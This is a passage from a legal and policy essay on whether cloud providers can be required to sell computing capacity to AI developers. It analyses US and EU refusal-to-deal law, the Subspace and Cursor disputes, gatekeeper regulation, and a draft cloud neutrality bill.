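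The second element is harder to meet. A start-up cannot duplicate Amazon's data centres, but it doesn't need to if another company will rent it equivalent machines. Oracle and CoreWeave both supply large clusters, and even a direct rival may be willing to sell capacity. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns the competing Grok models, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. The Ninth Circuit held in a 1991 case about airline reservation systems that a facility is essential only if its owner has the power to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it. With this many suppliers, no single cloud provider is likely to have the power to eliminate competition in AI models.

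The chip shortage weakens this reply but does not quite defeat it. Another supplier is little use to a developer if that supplier's machines are all taken until next year. Switching can also be slow and expensive for a developer that keeps its data with one provider and has written its software for that provider's systems. But if every supplier is full, the developer's problem is a general lack of capacity, which no single company controls.

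Denial, the third element, would be easy to prove if the provider closed the developer's account. Courts also treat an offer on plainly unreasonable terms as a denial. A late delivery date is harder to challenge, because the developer would need to show that the delay was not just due to high demand. The developer must also be a competitor. Anthropic competes with Google's Gemini models, whereas a hospital that rents machines from Google to store its records does not compete with Google in any relevant way.

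Whether sharing is feasible depends on the product. Amazon would struggle to argue that it is impractical to rent a rival the same virtual machine it rents to everyone else. But a cluster may be physically unavailable, and antitrust law does not generally require a company to break existing contracts to make room for a rival. Unlike the electricity companies, a cloud provider would have no duty to build more capacity.

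A single provider would therefore probably defeat an essential-facilities claim today on the first two elements. A developer that needed an unusual cluster and could not get one from another provider would, however, have a better case.

### Subspace's claim against Amazon

Subspace brought a refusal-to-deal claim against AWS, the largest cloud provider. It sold a service that reduced delays in internet traffic, which is important for fast multiplayer games. The service relied on "peering", a direct connection between two networks, to exchange traffic with AWS. Subspace's biggest customer was Epic Games, which ran *Fortnite* on AWS.

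According to Subspace, AWS delayed and then refused further connections that Epic wanted, and steered Epic towards its own product, Direct Connect. Subspace lost the Epic contract and closed down. Its successor, Subspace Omega, sued in November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Web Services Accused of Monopolizing Web Traffic Services* (2023) reported its allegation that Subspace could no longer serve Epic adequately after AWS ended its peering agreement with Subspace.

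Judge Tana Lin of the federal court for the Western District of Washington dismissed Subspace's antitrust claims on 22 December 2025 but let it try again. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026) summarises her reasons. She dealt separately with two markets that Subspace had proposed.

The first was the market for reducing delays on AWS. Judges are wary of markets limited to one company's product, because that company will almost always have a monopoly in them. The Ninth Circuit allows them only if customers could neither have known about the restriction nor worked out its lifetime cost when they chose the main product, and would now find it expensive to leave. Lin accepted that leaving AWS was costly, but found that Subspace had not adequately explained why customers could not estimate the cost in advance, or why services outside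 AWS did not belong in the same market.

The second was cloud computing as a whole, which Subspace accused AWS of trying to monopolise. An attempt claim requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Lin held that Subspace had sufficiently alleged anticompetitive conduct, a refusal to deal under Aspen, because AWS had been giving it access and then stopped.

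The claim failed on the other two requirements. Subspace had alleged only a general intent to monopolise. It also put AWS's share of the world cloud market at 40% in 2022. Lin found that share too low without a good reason to think that AWS's competitors could not expand. The Ninth Circuit had held in Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield (1995) that a 44% share can be enough for an attempt claim, but only if newcomers face high barriers and existing rivals cannot increase their output.

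AI developers could rely on that condition. If AWS raised its prices for ordinary web hosting, Microsoft and Google could take on the customers who left. They may be unable to do the same for customers who rent AI chips, because they can't get enough chips or electricity. A 40% share of the market for AI clusters might therefore give a provider more market power than a 40% share of web hosting. A developer would have to show that the shortage was likely to last, and the providers could answer that they are all adding capacity quickly.

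Lin also let Subspace's state-law claims of interference with its business relationships proceed, so they got further than Parler's similar claim did in 2021.

MLex's *Subspace files third amended US antitrust complaint against Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that Subspace filed the new complaint on 21 January 2026. Subspace still called the refusal of peering anticompetitive, but by April it was relying on a much narrower market, the hosting of competitive real-time multiplayer games. It argued that the difficulty of switching providers protects Amazon's power in that market, according to MLex's *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026). Amazon had again asked the court to dismiss the case.

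Subspace had gone out of business before it sued, and more than two years after the suit began, the parties were still arguing about whether the complaint stated a valid claim. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust enforcement afterward, and this case supports their view. A complete victory would bring Subspace's owners money but would not restore the competition that the company offered in 2021.

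### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, let its users choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November.

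OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Clubic, Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex.

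Cursor could have met some of the Ninth Circuit's conditions. It had been a customer for nearly four years, and OpenAI sold the same models to many other software companies. But given the history of broken contracts, Cursor would have struggled to show that exclusion was the only conceivable reason for OpenAI's decision to cut it off. OpenAI was also not refusing every sale. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. The ski company in Aspen had rejected that kind of full-price arrangement.

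Market power would have been an even bigger obstacle. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). He had a reason to reassure customers, and the figure measures Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, not OpenAI's share of the market. Still, it is hard to call OpenAI's models essential to Cursor if about 95% of that traffic goes elsewhere.

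A court may let a claim over lost access proceed if the plaintiff alleges real monopoly power. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a case in which Phhhoto, a photo-sharing start-up, accuses Meta of monopolising personal social networking. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026) reported that the case would move to evidence-gathering on several points, including Meta's decision to cut off a tool that Phhhoto used to find its users' friends on Instagram.

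The Cursor cutoff never took place. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models available in the tool and adds its more advanced Astra models. It also includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies did not publish the financial terms.

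Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Either way, SpaceX regained access by bargaining, and it had far more to bargain with than an ordinary start-up. Truell had said Cursor trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Antitrust law gave him no right to neutrality, and a small company in Cursor's position would have had to hope for a new contract or change suppliers.

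### Customers refused for their politics or their risks

All of these claims require harm to competition, not just to the customer. Parler was not competing with AWS when AWS dropped it in 2021, and AWS had little to gain in any market from Parler's disappearance, so Parler's unsuccessful antitrust claim had to involve Twitter, which did compete with Parler. Even if AWS had been a monopolist, dropping a customer because of its users' posts would not have helped AWS keep its monopoly.

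The same reasoning applies to most safety refusals. If a provider closes a small developer's account because it fears the developer's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider is not excluding a competitor unless it or a partner sells competing models. The developer may lose its business and still have no antitrust claim. European competition law uses different tests for refusals, but it also protects competition, not fair treatment for its own sake.

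A provider that has its own AI laboratory could use safety as a pretext for holding back a rival. The rival could point to evidence that the provider's laboratory was training an equally dangerous model at the time. But under the Ninth Circuit's test, excluding competition must be the only conceivable reason for the refusal, so a provider with mixed motives might well win if its safety concern was plausible. The test therefore gives providers wide latitude to refuse customers over honest safety concerns, but it also protects some pretextual refusals.

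Providers run a greater legal risk if they act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, and courts judge a joint refusal more strictly than an independent one. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Cloud providers that agreed to cut off a reckless developer might have better arguments, because they would be responding to one customer's conduct rather than suppressing price competition. But each would run less legal risk by deciding alone, even though a developer refused by one provider could then try the next.

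## Refusal of access in European competition law

A dominant company has less freedom to refuse customers in the European Union than in the United States. Article 102 of the EU's main economic treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has counted some refusals as abuses since the 1970s. In United Brands (1978), for example, a banana importer broke the law by cutting off a Danish distributor that had helped advertise a competitor's bananas. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, the Court doesn't require proof that the refusal's only conceivable purpose was to exclude competition.

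What a refused customer must prove depends on whom the owner built the infrastructure for, who paid for it, and whether another law already gave outsiders access to it.

### The Bronner conditions

The main test comes from Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (1998). Mediaprint's newspapers had nearly half of Austria's daily circulation, and it ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. Oscar Bronner published a much smaller daily, *Der Standard*, and offered to pay Mediaprint to deliver it too. The Court held that refusing access to such a service is an abuse only if three conditions are met:

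1. Access is indispensable to the other company's business, because no actual or potential substitute exists.
2. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that company in the market where it wants to compete.
3. The refusal has no objective justification.

Bronner's case failed on the first condition. Readers could get *Der Standard* by post or from shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. Bronner said its circulation was too small to support its own delivery service, but the Court asked whether a second service could cover its costs with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

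An AI start-up's claim for access would fail in the same way. The start-up could not rely on being too small to build a data centre, because the test is whether a second provider as large as the existing one could survive, and several large providers already do.

### Telephone lines, railway tracks and a charging app

The Court has since limited the cases to which Bronner applies. Slovak Telekom owned the telephone lines into Slovak homes, and regulation required it to let competitors use them. It offered access on terms that the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, considered unfair. In 2021 the Court held that the Commission did not have to prove that access was indispensable, because the company was already legally required to give access.

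The journal article *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* groups Slovak Telekom with TeliaSonera (2011), in which the Court also did not apply the Bronner test where a dominant firm gave access on unfair terms. TeliaSonera concerned wholesale prices that left competitors no margin, the same complaint that failed in linkLine. In Europe, a rival laboratory could challenge such prices without first proving a duty to deal, if the provider were dominant and the prices were likely to drive out equally efficient competitors.

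In Lithuanian Railways (2023), the state railway company tore up 19 kilometres of track that a large customer could have used to switch to a Latvian railway. According to JD Supra, the Court treated the destruction as a separate kind of abuse and left the Bronner test in place for infrastructure that a dominant company has developed for its own business. The Lithuanian state owned the track and had paid for it, so the railway company had no investment of its own to protect.

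The largest step came in February 2025 with a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Enel X Italia, which manages more than 60% of Italy's electric vehicle charging stations, wanted its JuicePass app to work with the system. Developers adapt their apps using Google's templates, but it had none for charging apps. Google refused to make one because of security concerns and limited resources, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Essential Facility Doctrine and Google Android Auto Case C-233/23* (2025). Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

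Google argued that access could not be indispensable, since use of JuicePass was growing without it (Van Bael & Bellis 2025). The Court held that access did not have to be indispensable here, because that condition protects a company that has built something for its own use, and Google had developed Android Auto for other companies to use as well. Refusing access to such a platform can therefore be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers. The authority still has to show that the refusal could harm competition, and the app's continued success is relevant but not decisive evidence on that point.

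The journal article criticises the Court for no longer requiring indispensability in a case of outright refusal, even though the Court created the condition for such cases. It argues that this change weakens companies' incentives to innovate.

### Lukoil and infrastructure bought from the state

Ten months later the Court confirmed that Bronner still protects some owners who did not build their own infrastructure. Bulgaria's competition authority had fined the oil company Lukoil for refusing others access to fuel stores, port terminals and pipelines. The state had paid for these facilities, and Lukoil had acquired them through privatisation or, in some cases, held them under a concession. The authority thought Bronner should not apply, because there were no investment incentives to protect (Schoenherr).

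The Court disagreed on 18 December 2025. In LexBlog's summary, Bronner applies to privatised facilities if the company paid a competitive price for them and is free to decide who may use them. A buyer that paid full price has as much to lose from forced sharing as a company that built its own facility. According to Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026), the judgment widens the scope of Bronner after Android Auto had narrowed it.

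The second requirement matters where regulation already limits the owner's choice. The Commission has suggested that Bronner doesn't apply if a refusal breaks rules for a particular industry. Wolters Kluwer's *Lukoil I* finds some support for this in the judgment, but allows for possible exceptions where those rules ignore the owner's investment. If the EU imposed a duty to serve on cloud providers, a customer refused service in breach of that duty might therefore also have an easier competition claim.

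Under current law, Lukoil mostly favours cloud providers. They generally build data centres with their own money or buy them at market prices, so a developer could not avoid the Bronner test by pointing to public funding. The result might differ for a publicly funded AI cluster that a government transferred cheaply to a company.

### Did the provider build its cloud for others?

The reasoning in Android Auto seems to apply even more strongly to a public cloud than to Google's dashboard system. Google had opened that system to only a few kinds of app, whereas Amazon offers virtual machines to almost anyone with a payment card. Renting them out is the purpose of the business, so an order to accept one more customer would not take away anything Amazon had meant to keep for itself. On this view, a dominant provider that turned away a rival AI laboratory could not defend the refusal simply by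 showing that the laboratory could buy computing power elsewhere.

The providers could answer that Android Auto was about compatibility. Once Google has written a template for charging apps, any number of them can use it at little extra cost, whereas a chip rented to one customer is unavailable to others. A data centre also resembles Lukoil's storage tanks, and Macfarlanes' *Old economy, old rules* reads the Lukoil judgment as confirming that Bronner is still relevant to traditional, physical infrastructure.

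Scarcity is a good reason to let providers ration their chips, but it does not mean that they built the capacity for their own use. A hotel also has a limited number of rooms and is still open to the public. Android Auto's lower threshold should therefore probably apply to standard virtual machines. Bronner should govern the private clusters on which Google trains Gemini, since Google built those for itself. Negotiated clusters are harder to classify because the provider intends to rent them out, but often to a particular customer whose contract paid for their construction.

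This approach would reward companies for keeping new capacity to themselves. A provider could designate a data centre for internal use before building it and claim the protection of Bronner, while a competitor that opened its data centre to outside customers would face the lower threshold.

### Who would be dominant?

These rules apply only if the provider is dominant. The Court generally presumes dominance at 50% of a market (AKZO, 1991), and the EU courts have found it at just under 40% (British Airways, 2003). Amazon had 28% of the world cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, and 26% in the third quarter, according to Synergy. Neither share would normally be enough to establish dominance.

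The answer might be different if the market were defined as national. *Actions on Cloud and Business Software*, a March 2026 paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services. With that share, either company might be dominant if customers found it hard to leave. But an AI developer can often train its model in another country, so a court might not accept a national market for training clusters.

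Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*. Unlike section 2 of the Sherman Act, Article 102 expressly covers abuse by "one or more" companies, so several providers could in theory be dominant together. In Airtours (2002), a merger case, an EU court required evidence that such companies could monitor one another and punish any that departed from a common policy. Cloud providers would have trouble monitoring one another's deals for large clusters, because they negotiate the prices privately. They also compete openly for AI customers, which makes a common policy hard to prove.

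A claim would therefore be most likely to succeed in a narrow market, such as clusters of the latest chips available within a few months. The developer would need the same evidence as in an American case, but a provider's market share of 40% or 50% would help the claim more than it would in America.

### Safety and security as justifications

A dominant provider may still refuse access if it has an objective justification, whichever threshold applies. In Android Auto, the Court accepted in principle that Google could refuse to provide a template if doing so would compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or if making one was impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise, Google had to produce the template within a reasonable time, though it could charge an appropriate fee. Limited resources therefore affected the timing and price of access but did not excuse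 a refusal. The Court left Italy's Council of State to decide whether Google's reasons were valid.

Google had to prove its justification, and a cloud provider would have to as well. If a developer's software were attacking other customers' machines, logs of the attack would probably be enough to justify an immediate suspension, because the attack would endanger the platform itself.

A refusal is harder to justify when the provider fears that a customer's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Training such a model need not damage the provider's computers or endanger its other customers, so neither of the grounds in Android Auto clearly covers the refusal. The provider would have to argue that protecting the public is also an objective justification.

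The main obstacle to that argument is Hilti v Commission (1991). Hilti made nail guns and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, claiming those nails were dangerous. The EU's lower court replied that Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, so a dominant company should not remove products from the market on its own initiative. Hilti had never asked the authorities to act. An AI developer could similarly argue that the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models, and that a worried cloud provider should report its concerns to the Commission.

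The provider could distinguish Hilti in two ways. Hilti sold nails itself and gained directly from excluding the others, whereas a provider with no AI laboratory or stake in one gains little by losing a customer. A regulator can also recall a bad batch of nails, but it may be unable to recover a dangerous model once someone has copied it. This second difference would more readily justify suspending a customer while the authorities investigate than banning it permanently.

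To justify refusing a developer on public safety grounds, a provider would in practice need evidence of a specific danger that existed when it refused, such as test results or the developer's own plans. It would also have to show why a milder measure, such as monitoring the training run or requiring outside tests, would not have been enough, and that it applied the same standard to others, including its own laboratory. A provider with mixed motives would have to defend the refusal on its merits, whereas in the Ninth Circuit it might not have to.

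Limiting supply is easier to justify during a shortage. During the oil crisis of 1973–74, BP cut its deliveries to an occasional Dutch customer much more than its deliveries to regular ones. The Commission called this an abuse, but the Court of Justice annulled the decision in 1978, holding that BP could give priority to its regular customers. A cloud provider short of chips could cite this case to defend serving its regular customers before a new developer. The case would be less useful to a provider that had given priority to its own AI laboratory.

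### Gatekeeper rules in Brussels and London

The EU and the UK can also regulate large digital companies without first proving an abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are an important route between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for cloud computing, and a third into whether the DMA's rules suit the industry.

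On 25 June 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*). Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission pointed to their size, the cost of switching away from them, and the growing importance of their AI tools and partnerships when customers choose a cloud. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growth. Reuters reported on 30 November, in an article carried by CNA, that the Commission was set to confirm its view and would decide within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

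Designation would not in itself give AI developers a right to be served. The DMA requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. It also forbids disproportionate conditions for terminating a service, but according to its preamble this is meant to protect customers who want to leave, so Amazon could probably keep its right to end a contract on 30 days' notice. The obligations that would apply to cloud services mainly concern switching providers, moving data and the use of customers' data to compete with them. Reuters' sources said that Amazon and Microsoft would also face new conditions, but did not describe them.

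In the UK, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it. The rules can require fair and reasonable terms and forbid discrimination, so they could come close to a duty to serve. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power in cloud services and recommended that the CMA consider giving them this status. It also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud.

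The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritise the strategic market status (SMS) investigations into cloud services, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reported. It opened one into Microsoft's business software instead. Amazon and Microsoft had meanwhile agreed to drop their data-transfer fees for British customers who switch providers, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. These steps make a refusal less damaging, but only for a customer that another provider will accept.

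On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It said that both companies had made progress on cloud services but needed to do more, and promised another update in spring 2027. A Microsoft spokesperson welcomed the CMA's "acknowledgement" that Microsoft's position in cloud does not justify designation, in a statement reported by The Indian Express in *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA, however, kept a full cloud investigation under review.

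The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* says the proposal dates from 3 June 2026 and adoption is planned for late 2027. The Act would create four levels of assurance that a cloud service is independent of foreign control, which public bodies would use when choosing suppliers. Techzine describes another part of the plan, a "EuroCloud Federation" through which member states could pool their unused capacity. These measures could give some customers more choice, but they would not oblige Amazon or Microsoft to accept a private AI developer as a customer.

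## Proposals to make cloud providers serve all comers

American law gives customers no general right to buy cloud compute, and the measures now in progress in Europe would not create one. Several research groups want legislation that would come close. Most of their proposals would split the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from their AI businesses (structural separation) and require cloud providers to treat customers equally.

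Narechania and Sitaraman give priority to separation, which would bar cloud companies from owning AI laboratories. A cloud company that owns no laboratory has none to favour, and a regulator can check ownership without studying how the company treats each customer. Equal treatment is harder to enforce because the regulator has to audit prices and queues, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But a separated cloud company could still pick its customers and charge them different prices, so Narechania and Sitaraman would also require it to serve all comers at uniform, public prices.

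The Open Markets Institute's 2025 report *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, by Max von Thun and Claire Lavin, proposes requiring the dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses. It also proposes a dedicated regulator to ensure access for all comers, audit the providers and test whether they could withstand a crisis. For Europe, *Taming the Hyperscalers*, by von Thun and Colville, proposes a formal duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The access duty in the Digital Markets Act does not extend to cloud services.

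| Proposal | Separation | Access | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud split from AI models and applications | Open to all comers | Uniform and public |
| Open Markets Institute | Dominant companies sell their cloud businesses | Open to all comers | Fair, transparent and non-discriminatory |
| von Thun and Colville | Separate ownership, or separate operation within one company | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory | Covered by the same duty |
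| Ramzanali | Cloud split from AI models, applications and finished software | No discrimination among similar users | Public, with no volume discounts or credits |

The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* describes concentration in cloud computing and the development of AI as "mutually reinforcing", because larger models need more data and computing power, which a few companies control. Ramzanali lists two longer reports from the institute, by Vipra and West (2023) and by Brennan, Kak and West (2025), among works that discuss separation and neutrality rules for the cloud. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* encourages local campaigns against new data centres. If those campaigns succeeded, an equal-access rule would help fewer customers because there would be less capacity to share.

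Some calls for neutrality have little to do with whether providers must accept a customer. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, argues for "cloud neutrality" and lists barriers such as incompatible systems, bundled software and high fees for moving data out. These barriers mostly affect existing customers who want to leave, not applicants whom every provider has turned away.

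### Suppliers that own part of their customers

These proposals respond to a conflict of interest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing power to AI developers, compete with some of them and own shares in others. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, reported on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. By Ramzanali's count, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google at least $2 billion. The deals gave the providers a mixture of equity, shares of revenue, exclusive rights, some control and sensitive information. The developers also committed to spending on their partners' clouds, so part of the investment came back as revenue.

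According to Ramzanali's summary, the FTC staff found that large providers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI developers in which they had invested. One provider pushed a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. These findings are good evidence for rules on price and priority but weaker evidence for a duty to accept every applicant, because neither involves a provider rejecting a developer outright.

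The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* illustrates the problem with a start-up that receives free credits from AWS and builds its product with Amazon's tools. It then finds that Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, offers Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's, and that moving its data to Microsoft's cloud will cost money. The leading providers did divide up the top models this way in August 2025, but when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that customers could get the model through both Bedrock and Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

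Financial ties between cloud providers and AI developers, however, have spread. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The next month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Anthropic now has investments from all three leading providers, so none of them has an obvious reason to deny it chips. A new developer, by contrast, has to compete for those chips with laboratories partly owned by its potential suppliers.

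### Splitting the cloud from AI

Congress once used separation to deal with a similar conflict. Many American railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over their competitors'. The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore forbade railways to carry goods in which they had an interest, except timber. The Supreme Court weakened the rule three years later by holding that a railway could still own shares in a coal company.

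Section 101 of Ramzanali's draft bill would be harder to avoid. From twelve months after the law took effect, a cloud provider could not "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service. A beneficial interest includes access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Because the definition of a provider includes its parent company, Microsoft would have to give up either Azure or a large part of the rest of its business, including the online version of Office. Twelve months is a short deadline for this. AT&T took two years to complete the break-up it agreed to in January 1982.

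Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a break-up. Investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers would rather buy from a cloud company that doesn't compete with them. But the companies haven't separated voluntarily. They may think that owning both businesses is worth more, perhaps because of the advantages that worry the proposal's supporters.

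The bill also covers some businesses that it probably should not. It exempts AI only if a provider uses it solely to improve its own operations and does not offer it to customers, so a separated AWS could not sell even a simple speech-recognition tool. If selling access to a model counts as a platform service, OpenAI is also a cloud provider, and section 101 would forbid it to own its models. A court could avoid this result by reading "platform" to mean only a place where customers run their own applications, but Congress should settle the question itself.

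Ramzanali deliberately leaves out private clouds, so Meta could go on building data centres for its own AI work. Google could in principle avoid separation if it stopped renting computers to others. It is unlikely to give up a business that brings in roughly $27 billion a quarter, but it could keep the newest chips for its own laboratory and sell the rest of the cloud business. The draft has no rule for dividing the chips.

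### What section 102 would forbid

Separation would remove one motive for refusing a rival. Section 102, on "cloud neutrality", would make it unlawful for a provider "to discriminate among similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. The rule would cover customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, so Amazon could not give Anthropic better terms than a similar developer.

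Section 102 bans discrimination but does not oblige a provider to serve all comers, as neutrality rules can. A provider could refuse every training run above a certain size as long as it also refused its partners' runs. The distinction would rarely matter for ordinary virtual machines. Amazon rents them to almost anyone, so a rejected applicant could usually point to a similar customer that Amazon had accepted.

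The draft doesn't define "users", and the word may not cover a rejected applicant, who has never used the service. A court would probably protect applicants anyway, since a ban on discrimination in access would otherwise achieve very little.

Section 102 also bans a list of specific practices, whether or not the customers concerned are alike. Providers could not:

- offer discounts for volume or committed spending
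- offer cloud credits or other free trials
- bundle cloud services with unrelated products
- favour affiliated companies when supply is short
- charge customers for moving data out
- use private information about customers to guide other parts of the business

The ban on credits would hurt some of the people the bill is meant to help, because start-ups, computer science students and publicly funded researchers all receive them. France's competition authority, which Ramzanali cites, objects that credits reach customers just as they are making long-term choices, and that small providers can't afford to match them. Both points are reasonable, but they would also support a narrower rule that capped credits or allowed them only for research and teaching.

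The bill would require providers to publish all their prices, their rules for setting priorities and their "policies related to denial of service". It sets no rules for what a denial policy may contain, and no official would have to approve it. Publication would still help rejected customers, who could compare the policy with the provider's reasons for rejecting them and with its treatment of others.

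The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the bill. Any person or business injured by a violation could also sue, unless a foreign adversary controlled the business. A successful plaintiff would recover three times its losses. It would not have to prove that the provider was dominant or that the provider competed with it. Parler could have sued AWS under such a law without alleging a conspiracy with Twitter, if it had found a similar site that AWS treated better.

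### The missing words on lawful and reasonable use

In his explanation of the bill, Ramzanali says it protects similarly situated customers "seeking lawful and reasonable use" of cloud services. Section 102 omits those words and gives no grounds on which a provider may refuse a customer. If Congress passed the bill as written, judges would apply its text rather than a research group's commentary.

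Unlawful uses would raise few difficulties. Section 302 leaves other laws in force, so a provider would still have to obey sanctions, and a customer planning a crime would have little basis for claiming to be similar to law-abiding customers. The difficult cases involve projects that are lawful but dangerous.

Suppose two biotechnology start-ups each want to rent 64 chips for a week and can pay the list price. One plans to train a model that designs enzymes for detergents. The other wants to predict which mutations would help a virus spread, and no law forbids this. If the provider refused the virus project, it would have to persuade a court that the purpose of the work put the two customers in different situations.

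Old railway cases suggest the result would be hard to predict. The Interstate Commerce Act banned discrimination between customers in "substantially similar circumstances". In Wight v. United States (1897), the Supreme Court held that these words referred to the carriage itself, so a railway could not favour a merchant merely because a rival line was competing for his business. Later that year, in the Alabama Midland case, the Court let railways consider competition under a different section of the Act. A judge who followed Wight would probably compare only the computing services the two start-ups wanted, and the virus project would win.

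The damages rule would also discourage providers from refusing such projects. A provider that wrongly refused the virus project could owe triple damages, but section 102 would not penalise a provider that accepted it, even if the model later helped someone to cause an outbreak.

Adding "lawful and reasonable use" to the section would give the provider an argument, though a court would still have to decide what was reasonable. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2021 that never passed, was more specific. It would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products, but given them a defence for narrowly tailored measures to protect safety. Ramzanali adapts some of his definitions from that bill, but section 102 has no such defence.

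Section 203, the bill's know-your-customer clause, does not fill the gap. It would order the Commerce Department to finalise a rule, proposed in January 2024, that requires IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but to remove the parts about training large AI models. Ramzanali cites civil society groups that thought those parts addressed unproven risks and would be hard to administer. A provider would therefore learn who a foreign customer was, but not necessarily what it was training. The clause would not require identity checks on American customers.

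Narechania and Sitaraman are more open to screening. They suggest that the law could require users to hold a licence, or could make cloud providers or model developers liable for what their customers do, which would push these companies to screen applicants. They acknowledge that compliance could keep newcomers out of the market. A duty to serve would make liability even more awkward, because a provider could be sued for accepting a customer and also for turning the same customer away.

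### A laboratory with 100,000 chips and a start-up with 64

Customers can also differ commercially. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips for three years, or about 2.6 billion chip-hours, while a start-up rents 64 chips of the same type for a week, or 10,752 chip-hours.

Suppose also that each chip costs the provider $1.50 an hour, whether or not anyone is renting it. The laboratory pays for every hour of its contract, so a price of $1.50 an hour covers the cost. The chips the provider sets aside for short rentals stand idle 40% of the time, so it has to charge $2.50 for each hour it sells to cover their cost.

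The two customers are therefore not similarly situated on price. If the provider charged both of them $2.50, the laboratory would pay about $2.6 billion more than its chips cost and would have a strong reason to build its own data centre. If the provider charged both $1.50, it would lose money on short rentals and might stop offering them.

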